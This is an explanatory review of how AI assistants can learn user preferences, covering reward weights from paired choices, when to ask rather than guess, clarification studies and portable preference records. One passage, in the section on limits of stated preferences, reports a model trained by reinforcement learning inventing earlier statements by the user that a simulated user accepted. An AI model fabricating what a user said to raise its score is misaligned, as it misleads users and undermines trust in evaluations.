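Asking a user about their preferences can make a model's answers worse. *PrefDisco* (2025), the benchmark from which Bose, Li and colleagues took their tasks, tested 21 models that asked about preferences before answering. In 29 per cent of the combinations of model and task, the answer suited the user less well than a generic one. The models seem to have overcorrected by changing things that were already acceptable. Models that asked more questions tended to do better (correlation 0.445). All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better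 at finding out what users prefer.

### Learning from paired choices

Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. Ana may not know how formal she wants to be until she sees two drafts. If a system records which drafts she picks, it can estimate a personal reward for her. The Bradley-Terry formula still turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability of a choice, but the score r_u now belongs to one user, u. It is a weighted sum of features:

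r_u(y) = w₁ f₁(y) + w₂ f₂(y) + …

The features f describe the answer and are the same for everyone, while the weights w are specific to the user u. Suppose the system rates each draft message to Ana's manager from 0 to 1 on directness and formality. Both of Ana's weights start at zero, so the system assigns every draft an equal chance of being chosen. She then makes three choices, all invented for this example.

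| Choice | Draft Ana picks (directness, formality) | Draft she rejects | New weight on directness | New weight on formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After each choice, the system refits the weights to all the choices so far. It looks for weights that make those choices probable, with a penalty on large weights so that a single click can't produce an extreme result. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate weights in this way. With a penalty of 0.25 × (w₁² + w₂²), the best weight for each feature satisfies

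w = 2 × Σ (1 − P(Ana's choice)) × (feature of chosen draft − feature of rejected draft)

where the sum runs over her choices. After the first choice, for example, weights of 0.44 and −0.44 give that choice a probability of 63 per cent. The two drafts differ by 0.6 in directness, and 2 × 0.37 × 0.6 is 0.44, so the equation balances.

The first choice moves both weights by the same amount because the draft Ana picked is both more direct and less formal, and her choice doesn't show which quality she liked. She then picks a draft that is more direct and more formal, which cancels the evidence against formality and doubles the weight on directness. For the last pair, the system estimates a 59 per cent probability that Ana will pick the more direct, less formal draft. She picks the other one, so the weight on directness falls and the weight on formality rises. If she had picked the more direct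 draft, the weights would have been 1.10 for directness and −0.32 for formality.

The system would now favour a formal greeting followed by a plain statement such as "The total on page four is incorrect." It reached this result without any information about Brazil, Japan or Canada. But three choices leave a lot of doubt, and the final weights give Ana's first choice a probability of only 52 per cent. Although Ana made her choices deliberately, the weights are still inferred attributes, because she never said she likes formal language.

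### Where the features come from

The example assumed that the system could already rate drafts on directness and formality. In practice, developers can learn such features from other people's choices. PReF, a system built by Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell records which answer the user preferred, and many may be blank. PReF approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones, one containing the users' weights and the other the features of the pairs. It then uses both as the starting point for training a neural network that can calculate the features of any new answer.

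A few features seem to be enough, since using more than six brought little improvement in tests based on PRISM. The researchers also trained PReF on simulated users with known traits and asked GPT-4 to label the features PReF had learned. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble some of those traits.

Once the features are fixed, the system only has to estimate a handful of weights from a new user's choices. Training a separate reward model for each person took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance. Sharing features also weakens the case for detecting culture at a cold start, because Ana benefits from the choices of everyone in the training data, whatever their background, and the system does not need to decide which group she belongs to.

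### Picking the next question

A system can learn faster by showing pairs that its current estimate leaves most uncertain. PReF considers all the weights that are still plausible for the user and looks for the pair on which their predictions differ most. If d is the difference in features between two answers, the squared uncertainty is proportional to

dᵀ H⁻¹ d, where H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The matrix H measures how much the earlier choices have revealed about each combination of features. A choice adds most to H when the predicted probability p was close to one half. The term βI comes from the penalty on large weights, and β is 0.5 in Ana's case.

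After her first choice, another pair with the same contrast would score 1.08. A pair in which one draft is both more direct and more formal scores 1.44, because she has not yet made a choice of that kind. This is why the second pair in the table was a good one to show her. PReF can generate such a pair instead of searching a list for one. It finds the combination of features for which its estimate of her preferences is least certain, then generates two answers at opposite ends of it. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

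The system that Bose, Li and colleagues built, CAPE, asks users to rate preferences such as "conversational tone" instead of comparing answers. It learns from earlier users which preferences go together and represents each new user by a hidden type. One of its strategies picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(type) − expected H(type after the answer)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all users are a formal type and half a casual type, which is one bit of uncertainty. If 90 per cent of formal users and 10 per cent of casual users want titles in e-mails, asking about titles reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. If half of each type like analogies, asking about them gives an answer that is just as hard to predict but reveals nothing about the user's other preferences. A system that always asked about the least predictable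 preference would rank these two questions equally.

CAPE chooses its next question based on the last answer. In one comparison, a simulated user who strongly wanted a conversational tone was next asked about humour, while one who strongly disliked it was asked about formal definitions. But five questions selected this way did only as well as six random ones. Most of the benefit came from correlations between preferences, which make almost any answer informative about the rest. Users in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) did not find carefully selected questions more challenging than those from other methods.

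### What a few questions gain

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. The other 15 choices were between GPT-4o's usual reply and a version adapted to the volunteer, who did not know that this half was a test. The volunteers picked the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent).

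The same study compared learned weights with written instructions. PRISM participants had described in their own words how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers that followed these descriptions beat ordinary answers 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for PReF after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. This comparison is probably biased towards PReF, because a language model simulated the participants' choices and judged the results. A real participant's description may contain wishes that the simulation missed.

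An older method, variational preference learning (VPL), uses a network to compress a user's choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an input. On simulated users, VPL and PReF had similar win rates after five choices (78 and 77 per cent), but after 20 choices PReF had risen to 85 per cent and VPL only to 80.

Results on real people's recorded choices are less consistent. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of weighted sum as PReF and reported a large gain on PRISM with only about four examples from each new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) retested LoRe alongside its own system, VRF, and found no such gain. The table shows how often each system predicted new users' choices correctly. PAL, another earlier system, scores an answer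 by its distance from an estimate of the user's ideal.

| System | Test by Bose, Xiong and colleagues | Test by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | not tested | 61.6% |

The two tests differed because Bose, Xiong and colleagues built on the internal features of an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained a small language model for each system. Still, a ten-point gain that disappears in another team's set-up is weak evidence that users would notice a difference. In the retest, all the personal reward models scored within two points of a single model used for everybody.

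VRF did produce more reliable probabilities, with a calibration error on PRISM 68 per cent lower than the pooled model's. It represents a user's preferences as a range instead of a single point. The range narrows as the user makes consistent choices and stays wide if their choices are few or inconsistent. This matters for Ana because a system should still treat its picture of her as provisional after three choices.

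CAPE also scored only slightly higher than a system that asked users nothing. Bose, Li and colleagues tested it on simulated users, with a scale on which 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. With five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. A system that asked nothing and assumed the population's average preferences scored about 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points.

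The model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the population average in three of the four subject areas. In one example, its first three questions were the same for eight users with entirely different preferences, and none concerned anything those users cared about.

### Values and demographics as predictors

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how well different facts about people predict their individual judgements. They compared demographics, examples of a person's earlier ratings, and a value profile, which is a short description in ordinary language such as "high tolerance for offensive language". For each kind of information, they trained a model to predict how people would rate new items. The useful information was the fall in the model's error compared with one that knew nothing about the rater:

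information = H(rating | item) − H(rating | item, facts about the rater)

The four largest datasets covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. Examples of earlier ratings predicted new ones best, and value profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in those examples. Demographics generally added little, even when the model received all of them together. For political opinions, however, political affiliation was highly predictive, and demographics predicted ratings better than value profiles did.

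The team also sorted raters into groups with similar value profiles. In the toxicity data, two such groups predicted ratings better than grouping people by country did. Giving the model both demographics and value profiles generally worked best, so demographics can still help when a system already knows something about a person's values.

However, a language model wrote the profiles in this study from people's earlier ratings, and the people did not declare their values themselves. The study therefore mainly shows that a person's past judgements are a better guide than their demographics. Profiles that people write themselves could be more accurate, because they know their own reasons, or less accurate, like the rule about .com addresses. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could edit an inferred profile, which is easier with a sentence than with a list of weights. Their dataset of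 chatbot preferences, from PRISM, was too small for confident comparisons.

### Limits of stated preferences

Bose, Li and colleagues cite work by Sundar (2020) showing that users give AI systems minimal information unless prompted. If Ana has to find a settings page herself, she may therefore never fill it in. The system can instead ask her a question when she needs an answer, or fall back on average preferences, which did fairly well in the CAPE experiment but suit people with unusual preferences least.

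Answers also depend on how the system words a question. Ana might take "direct" to mean short, frank or rude, and her setting would mean something different in each case. Asking her to choose between two drafts avoids the word, but the drafts may differ in other ways. If the more direct draft is always shorter, her choices won't show whether she prefers directness or brevity, so the system also has to show her some pairs in which the more direct draft is longer.

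A question can also create the preference it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written their own instructions, and found no shift. However, the check covered only five minutes of interaction, and it compared the share of each group that answered "yes", so it would miss opposite changes that cancelled out. Such influence is not always harmful. Participants said the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, and Ana may be glad to be asked who else will read her message.

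Leading questions are more dangerous when developers train a system to score well on preferences. In one of Bose, Li and colleagues' tests, the model trained by reinforcement learning invented earlier statements by the user, and the cooperative simulated user accepted them. A real user might object, but the example shows that a good score does not prove the system discovered a preference the user already had.

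Nobody can foresee every situation in which a stated preference will apply. Gârbacea points out that a person's preferences change with urgency and expertise, so an instruction that suits a beginner may soon be out of date. Preferences about one quality of an answer can also depend on its other qualities. Guan and colleagues describe a user who normally prefers short answers but wants more detail when the answer is highly professional, which a fixed weight on length can't represent.

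One response is to let the weights depend on the situation. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several reward models and mix them according to the prompt x:

P(1 preferred to 2 | x) = Σ P(k | x) × P_k(1 preferred to 2)

P(k | x) is the weight on reward model k for that prompt.

When a user makes a choice, MiCRo increases the weight on the reward models that predicted it. In the simplest version, this works like Bayes' rule, with the current weights in place of base rates. Suppose one reward model favours formal drafts and another favours casual ones, and they start with equal weights. Ana picks a formal draft. The formal model had given that choice a probability of 80 per cent, and the casual model had given it 30 per cent, so the weight on the formal model rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second network learns to predict such weights from the prompt and its context, so a message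 to Ana's manager and a message to her sister can get different weights.

This flexibility requires more data from each user. To learn that Ana is formal at work and casual at home, the system needs her choices from both settings. If it has only her choices from work, it must either write to her sister as formally as to her manager or rely on what other people want in messages to their families.

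## Choosing between guessing, asking and a neutral answer

A system that knows little about Ana Tanaka has three main options when she sends a message. It can adapt the answer to its best guess about her background, ask her a question first, or give a neutral answer meant to suit anyone. The best option depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a wrong guess would be for her, and how much trouble a question would be.

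### When the background makes no difference

Suppose Ana asks how warm it will be outside tomorrow, and the system's best guess is that she grew up in Brazil, Japan or Canada. Even a perfect detector would not change the answer, because people in all three countries give outdoor temperatures in Celsius. For other users, background does matter. Miao and colleagues treat 104 °F as the right reading for an American user and 40 °C as the right one for a French user.

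Decision theorists call the benefit of finding something out the value of information:

value of information = expected cost of the best answer now − expected cost of the best answer after finding out

For Ana's weather question, the expected penalty is zero whether or not the system knows her country, so finding out has no value. If a user is equally likely to be American or French, and using the wrong unit carries a penalty of 2, the best answer has an expected penalty of 1. Knowing the country reduces that to zero, so the information is worth 1. A system can check whether the country matters before it estimates anyone's background, by drafting an answer for each candidate country and comparing the drafts.

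### The decision rule

Let p be the system's confidence that an adaptation is right, L the cost of a wrong adaptation, and c the cost of asking. If a correct adaptation costs nothing and the user's reply settles the matter, adapting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and asking costs c. Adapting is then cheaper than asking only if

p > 1 − c/L

From Ana's two names, a system could calculate a 50 per cent probability that she is from Brazil. Suppose that adapting the answer to her question about her manager wrongly carries a loss of 10, because she might send a message that offends her manager or is too vague to get the report corrected. Asking a short question carries a loss of 1, and a neutral answer carries a loss of 3 because it is less useful than one that fits her. Adapting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10, or 5, so the system should ask. It would need more than 90 per cent confidence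 for adapting to beat asking, and more than 70 per cent for adapting to beat the neutral answer.

The choice changes with the stakes:

| Situation | Adapting | Asking | Neutral answer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's question, as above | 5 | 1 | 3 | Ask |
| Confidence rises to 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Adapt |
| Confidence is 95%, but a mistake costs 100 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Ask |
| Ana is in a hurry, so a question costs 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Neutral |
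| A trivial matter: a mistake costs 1, a neutral answer 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | Adapt |

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. If the system counted the same cue twice and became 90 per cent confident, it would calculate the same expected loss for adapting as for asking, but the real expected loss from adapting would still be 5.

A fixed confidence threshold can't adjust to these changes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the value of each possible question and ask it only if that value exceeded the penalty for asking. In one test, the models earned a reward of 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. The best fixed threshold was 90 per cent confidence when the penalty was small and 50 per cent when it was up to ten times larger. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in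 18 of 20 conditions. However, it still asked too many questions when the penalty was very large, and it assumed that a fifth question annoys people no more than the first.

People seem to follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked about 120 people how likely they were to ask for clarification before carrying out a request. Any uncertainty about the request raised the average rating by about 20 points out of 100, but greater uncertainty didn't raise it further. The risk of a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only 4 or 5 points.

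### Choosing the right question

The rule assumes that Ana's reply removes all doubt. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which applies the same reasoning to robots, adds the expected cost of the decision made after the reply to the cost of asking. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that Ana's reply leads to the wrong draft, the expected cost of asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 2, and the confidence needed for adapting to be better than asking falls to 80 per cent.

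A more serious problem is that p should be the probability that the adapted answer suits Ana, not the probability that she is Brazilian. Suppose a softly worded draft suits 60 per cent of people raised in Brazil, and a plain one suits 60 per cent of people raised elsewhere. Even if the system knew that Ana was raised in Brazil, the soft draft would have an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is worse than the neutral answer.

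With these numbers, asking Ana where she grew up would not help. The question would add a penalty of 1, and the neutral answer would still be best whatever she replied, for a total penalty of 4. Asking whether she wants to state the mistake plainly or let her manager find it also adds a penalty of 1, but it tells the system which answer to give. A system that asks a question should therefore usually ask what kind of answer the person wants, not where they come from.

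### Neutral answers

A neutral answer to Ana could explain how to check the total, suggest raising it before the report goes out, and offer a short, polite message that most offices would accept. It requires no guess and doesn't take up her time with questions. It also avoids the risk that trying to personalise the answer will make it worse. In *PrefDisco*, this harm was greatest in mathematics and logic, where about half of the 21 models did worse than with a generic answer. Personalisation helped most on a set of questions about social situations, which were the closest to Ana's.

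But an unadapted answer isn't necessarily neutral, since models' defaults lean towards particular countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was 52 points from the United States and 258 from China when the prompt named no country. One of Mistral's models was closest to Japan. A developer who wants a neutral answer has to design it, for example by leaving out assumptions about hierarchy, and test it on people from several backgrounds. The penalty of 3 in Ana's example would be higher for users far from the model's default.

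### Several versions, stated assumptions and corrections

A system can also give Ana two drafts, one plain and one softer, with a sentence on when each works. She gets something usable at once, and her choice is evidence of her preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people do something similar when there are few options. In one scenario from their experiment with 125 participants, a customer asked a bartender what drinks there were. When the customer's taste was unclear, participants more often chose to list everything if the bar had few drinks, and to ask a question if it had many. Drafts also multiply quickly, since three two-way choices, such as plain or soft, formal or casual, and written or spoken, make eight versions.

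Another option is to adapt the answer and state the assumption, as in "I've assumed you want to raise this privately first," so that Ana can correct it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists building an answer on an unstated assumption about the user's preference as a type of failure, along with asking what the user has already answered and confidently ignoring a sign that the user's preference has changed. The stated assumption should be about the answer, because "I've assumed you're Brazilian" would tell Ana little about what to correct and might offend her.

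If Ana can easily correct a wrong guess, the loss is the effort of asking for another draft rather than the harm of a bad message. With a loss of 1.5 for a correction, adapting has an expected loss of 0.75, which is less than that of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison. It generates several things the user might want, simulates their replies to a question and their corrections to an answer, and picks the option with the higher expected value. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods in that test needed more.

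In a separate test on household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the simulated users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test REVOIR on real users, who can only correct mistakes they notice. Ana would notice a draft that sounded wrong, but she might not realise that advice to wait a week came from a guess about her culture.

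### A cultural guess that the user corrects

*Culturally Yours* is a working example of this approach. Pandey, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally Yours*, built a reading assistant that explains references a reader may not know, such as "golden arches" for McDonald's. It works as follows:

1. The reader enters a web address and their country, region and age group.
2. GPT-4o uses these details to guess which phrases the reader won't know. The tool highlights them as unfamiliar or somewhat familiar and explains them.
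3. The reader removes highlights they don't need, adds phrases the tool missed, and changes the familiarity ratings.
4. The tool adds these corrections to its prompt, either as a list of phrases or as a summary of the reader's knowledge of food, politics and literature and their level of education.
5. The revised prompt chooses the highlights in the next article.

This suits a cultural first guess, because an unnecessary highlight does little harm and can be removed with a click. The guess was still rough, as 13 people from eight countries who tried the tool on articles about food and politics made 57 to 59 corrections for every 100 phrases highlighted at the end. Ten of the 13 rated its personalisation 3 or 4 out of 5, and nobody gave it a 5.

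The study does not show how much the cultural guess helped, because every version of the tool started with one. It also averages the correction rates over successive articles, so they can't show whether readers had less to correct as the tool learned.

### Meta-cultural competence

Some of the same researchers argue that systems should aim to cope with cultures they don't know. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) adapts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In the original, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from statistical patterns alone. In the new version, the octopus has learned how several pairs of friends write to each other. Then a stranger arrives and asks to talk to a friend whose messages the octopus has never seen.

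The octopus could claim that the friend isn't there, but the stranger would then get no service. It could reply in the style of the other islanders, which the stranger would soon find incoherent. It could alternate between fixed periods of listening and replying, much as developers retrain models on new cultural data, but strangers won't arrive on schedule. Or it could notice that the stranger is different, keep the conversation going and start learning. Saha and colleagues favour this last strategy, which they call meta-cultural competence.

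Some researchers argue that no dataset can cover every culture, because any combination of region, age, job or interest can form one, and cultures keep changing. Most people belong to at least one group that the data barely covers.

They divide the skill into two parts. Variational awareness means knowing that practices differ, even without knowing which one applies. Explication and negotiation mean telling the user what the system has assumed and efficiently finding out the information it lacks. If a user asks which side of the road people drive on, without naming a country, a variationally aware model should be uncertain. People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Once the user names a country, it should fall to zero.

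Saha and colleagues tried this test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24 per cent of questions about Iran and 48 per cent of those about India and the United States. They present the test as a demonstration, and the model is small and old.

The test also works better for driving than for manners. Everyone in a country drives on the same side, but people in Brazil differ widely in how they would correct a manager, so a good model should still be uncertain about this after Ana mentions Brazil. On such topics, rewarding a model for becoming certain would reward stereotyping. The argument for negotiation doesn't have this problem, though Saha and colleagues leave open how to measure negotiation.

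### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A system may fail to ask when it should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they answered the questions, and another model checked whether their replies asked for clarification.

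Nine of the ten models recognised 55 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but all ten asked for clarification on only 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of them. These are the results for four of the models, without supporting documents:

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
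| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

The first column overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4 per cent) than on ambiguous ones. Instructions to answer directly probably discouraged clarifying questions, and adding supporting documents generally made them even less frequent.

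These models are old, but better reasoning does not seem to solve the problem by itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to work out a better answer, not to check whether it needed more information.

### Training models to ask

Developers can train models to ask useful questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With the same number of questions, training raised that share from 28 to 78 per cent. The improvement came from learning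 to ask rather than to guess, since the trained model did no better than the original without questions.

The researchers then tested both models with 76 people, who tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Over 456 rounds, people answered a median of three questions per round. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions (2.81 on average, against 4.90) and got pictures closer to the original. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each round took about a minute and a half less.

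These participants were paid and expected a bonus for good results, so most users may tolerate fewer than three questions. The participants could also look at the target picture throughout, while Ana has no finished message to consult and may find questions about tone harder to answer.

### How questions affect checking

Answering questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, which the assistant then followed in its reply. For everyone, two of the three replies broke a requirement stated in the task, for instance by recommending a lock that would arrive too late.

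People who had answered questions were more satisfied, and only 17 per cent agreed that the questions took extra effort. But they read each reply for 55 seconds on average, against 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52 per cent of the faulty replies unchanged, against 39 per cent. They were most likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. If a chatbot asks Ana how direct she wants to be, she may be less likely to notice that its draft cites the wrong page.

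The cost of asking should therefore include the mistakes that users miss because they were asked. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error that would cost Ana 20, and asking makes her 13 percentage points more likely to accept a draft with that error. This adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 20, or 0.26, to the cost of asking. Asking is still the best choice for her, but it might not be where errors are more common or more serious.

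Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should double-check the parts of an answer it asked the user about. Their experiment did not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored reply, so a reply tailored by guesswork might also make users less careful.

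## Storing preferences so that users can inspect, correct and move them

If Ana Tanaka tells an assistant how formal she wants to be with her manager, she should not have to repeat it every week. The assistant therefore has to keep a record that Ana can read, correct and take with her if she changes assistants. Software already does this for a few simple preferences, such as units and calendars.

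### Locale identifiers

Programs exchange language and regional settings as short codes called locale identifiers. An internet standard, BCP 47, defines the basic form: a code for the language, followed by optional codes such as one for the region. In this notation, en-CA is Canadian English and pt-BR is Brazilian Portuguese. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for representing text on computers, has added an extension for other settings. Ana's laptop might use this identifier:

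en-CA-u-ca-gregory-hc-h23-ms-metric

The letter u opens the extension, and the codes after it specify the Gregorian calendar, a 24-hour clock and metric measurements. Other codes can set the currency, the numerals or the first day of the week. One code sets these defaults to those of a different region, so someone can read British English with American formats.

Storing each convention as a separate setting suits a migrant better than a cultural label does. Ana can keep the 24-hour clock she grew up with and use Canadian dollars, and no program has to assign her to a country. This works because each setting has a short public list of values that every program interprets the same way.

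There is no such list for manners, so there is no code for "direct with colleagues but formal with my manager". BCP 47 allows private additions such as en-CA-x-direct, but other programs wouldn't be able to interpret them. The identifier also has no place for a date or a source, so it can't record whether Ana chose the 24-hour clock or it was the laptop's default.

Revealing more settings also makes people easier to track. Browser fingerprinting identifies a visitor by an unusual combination of settings, without a cookie or a login. A setting that a fraction p of users share gives a tracker log₂(1/p) bits of information, and about 20 bits are enough to single out one person in a million. Suppose one in 1,000 users in Toronto lists Brazilian Portuguese as a second language (10 bits) and one in four uses a 24-hour clock (2 bits). If the two settings are independent, the combination narrows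 a million users to 250. Browsers already send sites a list of preferred languages, and web standards groups have been wary of exposing more. Migrants are especially easy to track because their combinations are rarer. The pt-BR in Ana's list is also a cue to where she grew up.

A weather site can avoid learning which temperature unit a user prefers by sending the temperature in one standard unit and letting the user's phone convert it. A chatbot can't do the same with tone, because the model that writes the answer usually runs on the company's servers and needs the user's preference before it starts.

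### Accessibility standards

Accessibility standards come closer to what a chatbot needs, because they describe how a person wants to receive information. ISO/IEC 24751, an international e-learning standard from 2008, has one part for describing a learner's needs and preferences and another for describing digital resources, so that software can match the two. It covers functional needs, such as captions or large text, and leaves out diagnoses. A chatbot's profile could likewise record that Ana wants plain wording and leave out any guess about why.

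The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure (GPII), an international project, tried to let people carry such preferences from one device to another. A user would store them online or on a USB stick, and a library computer would then enlarge its text or start a screen reader. But every program needed a translation from the shared terms into its own settings, and the GPII never became a standard part of ordinary computers.

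### The parts of an entry

An entry in a chatbot's profile has to hold more than a setting and its value. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a March 2026 workshop on portable memory, proposes entries that people can read, each with a timestamp, a source, a category and a level of confidence. It also asks for a period of validity and a strict separation between what users declared and what a model inferred. Ana's profile might contain these two entries:

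| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Be direct, but keep the language formal when I write to my manager | Prefers to raise mistakes indirectly |
| Declared or inferred | Declared | Inferred |
| Source | Ana's written instructions | A guess that she grew up in Brazil, from her two names |
| Date | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Confidence | Certain that she wrote it | 50% |
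| Scope | Messages to her manager | All work messages |
| Expiry | After a year, or when she changes jobs | After 30 days |

The second entry is a guess about Ana's preferred wording, based on another guess about where she grew up. In the earlier invented figures, she has a 50 per cent chance of having grown up in Brazil, and soft wording suits 60 per cent of people raised there and 40 per cent of people raised elsewhere. The chance that it suits her is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50 per cent, no better than chance.

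The declared entry needs an expiry date too, because although Ana certainly wrote the instruction, it may no longer fit after she gets a new manager.

Suppose Ana finds the second entry and replaces it with "State mistakes plainly". The system should stop using the old entry at once and save the new one as declared, with her correction as the source. It should let her choose whether the new rule covers only her manager or everyone at work. It also has to block the old entry from returning, because her names are still in her account and would lead to the same inference the next day. But it shouldn't conclude that Ana grew up outside Brazil. She corrected only the preference, and the guess about her upbringing is true.

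Any other app that has already read the old entry also needs the correction. Stanford HAI warns that errors could spread between systems in this way, and leaves open who should be accountable for fixing them. A permanent log of changes helps Ana check what happened, but if it contains the full text of every old entry, a deleted guess will remain there. Logging an entry's number without its text would avoid this.

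### The Human Context Protocol

After Ana's three choices between drafts, the system in the earlier example had weights of 0.60 for directness and 0.44 for formality. Another company's model couldn't use those numbers because it rates drafts on different features. A preference written as an ordinary sentence is easier to move. *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, a position paper by Shah, South and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a layer of natural-language preferences that would belong to the user and work with any assistant. Users could share parts of it and withdraw access later.

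Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* proposes a server that would sit between assistants such as ChatGPT and the programs that store memories, without depending on how either works. The server would give an assistant three tools, which define the structure of the preferences, search them and update them. When Ana asks for help with her manager, an assistant could use the first tool to learn that her record covers writing style, the second to fetch her instruction about formality, and the third to save a change.

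Shah and colleagues built a working prototype to ground their discussion. Loyal Agents, a project involving the American consumer group Consumer Reports, lists an open-source demonstration. The Stanford lab still describes a reference implementation, a version for other developers to copy, as an aim. A prototype is evidence that the parts fit together, but testing whether people would maintain such a record, or get better answers from it, requires real users.

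A common protocol also doesn't guarantee that programs will interpret a memory the same way. Many AI applications connect to outside tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that MCP standardises how programs find and exchange memories, but not how they represent what the memories mean. It also cites MemCollab, a study in which agents built on different models did worse when they directly shared their memories. MemCollab studied task-solving rather than personal preferences, but one model could still take Ana's "direct" to mean brief while another takes it to mean frank.

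### A request from an outside app

The Stanford workshop, which the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division helped to organise, produced a more detailed design. It has five parts: a memory store, an authorisation service, a context router that selects what to disclose, an audit log, and an interface for outside apps. Suppose Ana tries a new e-mail app and asks it to draft the message to her manager. The request would go roughly as follows:

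1. The app asks to connect. Ana logs in and grants it access to her entries on work writing until the end of the month.
2. The app sends a search to the interface, with a description of the task.
3. The authorisation service checks that the app's permission is genuine, covers this kind of entry and has not run out.
4. The context router selects the entries that the task needs. It returns her two rules about formality and plain wording, and nothing about her family or upbringing.
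5. The audit log records which app read which entries, and when.
6. The app writes the draft. If Ana asks it to keep such messages under 100 words, it can submit that as a new entry, which the store keeps as a candidate with its provenance so that she can inspect it.

Stanford HAI insists that the system enforce these limits itself instead of trusting apps to follow them. The system can control what an app reads, but the e-mail app now has a copy of two entries, and withdrawing its permission only stops it from reading more. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025), which models a market of competing recommendation services, has separate rules for whether a profile follows the user to a new service and whether the old service has to delete what it holds. A system could satisfy the first rule completely and still leave copies of Ana's profile with every company she has tried.

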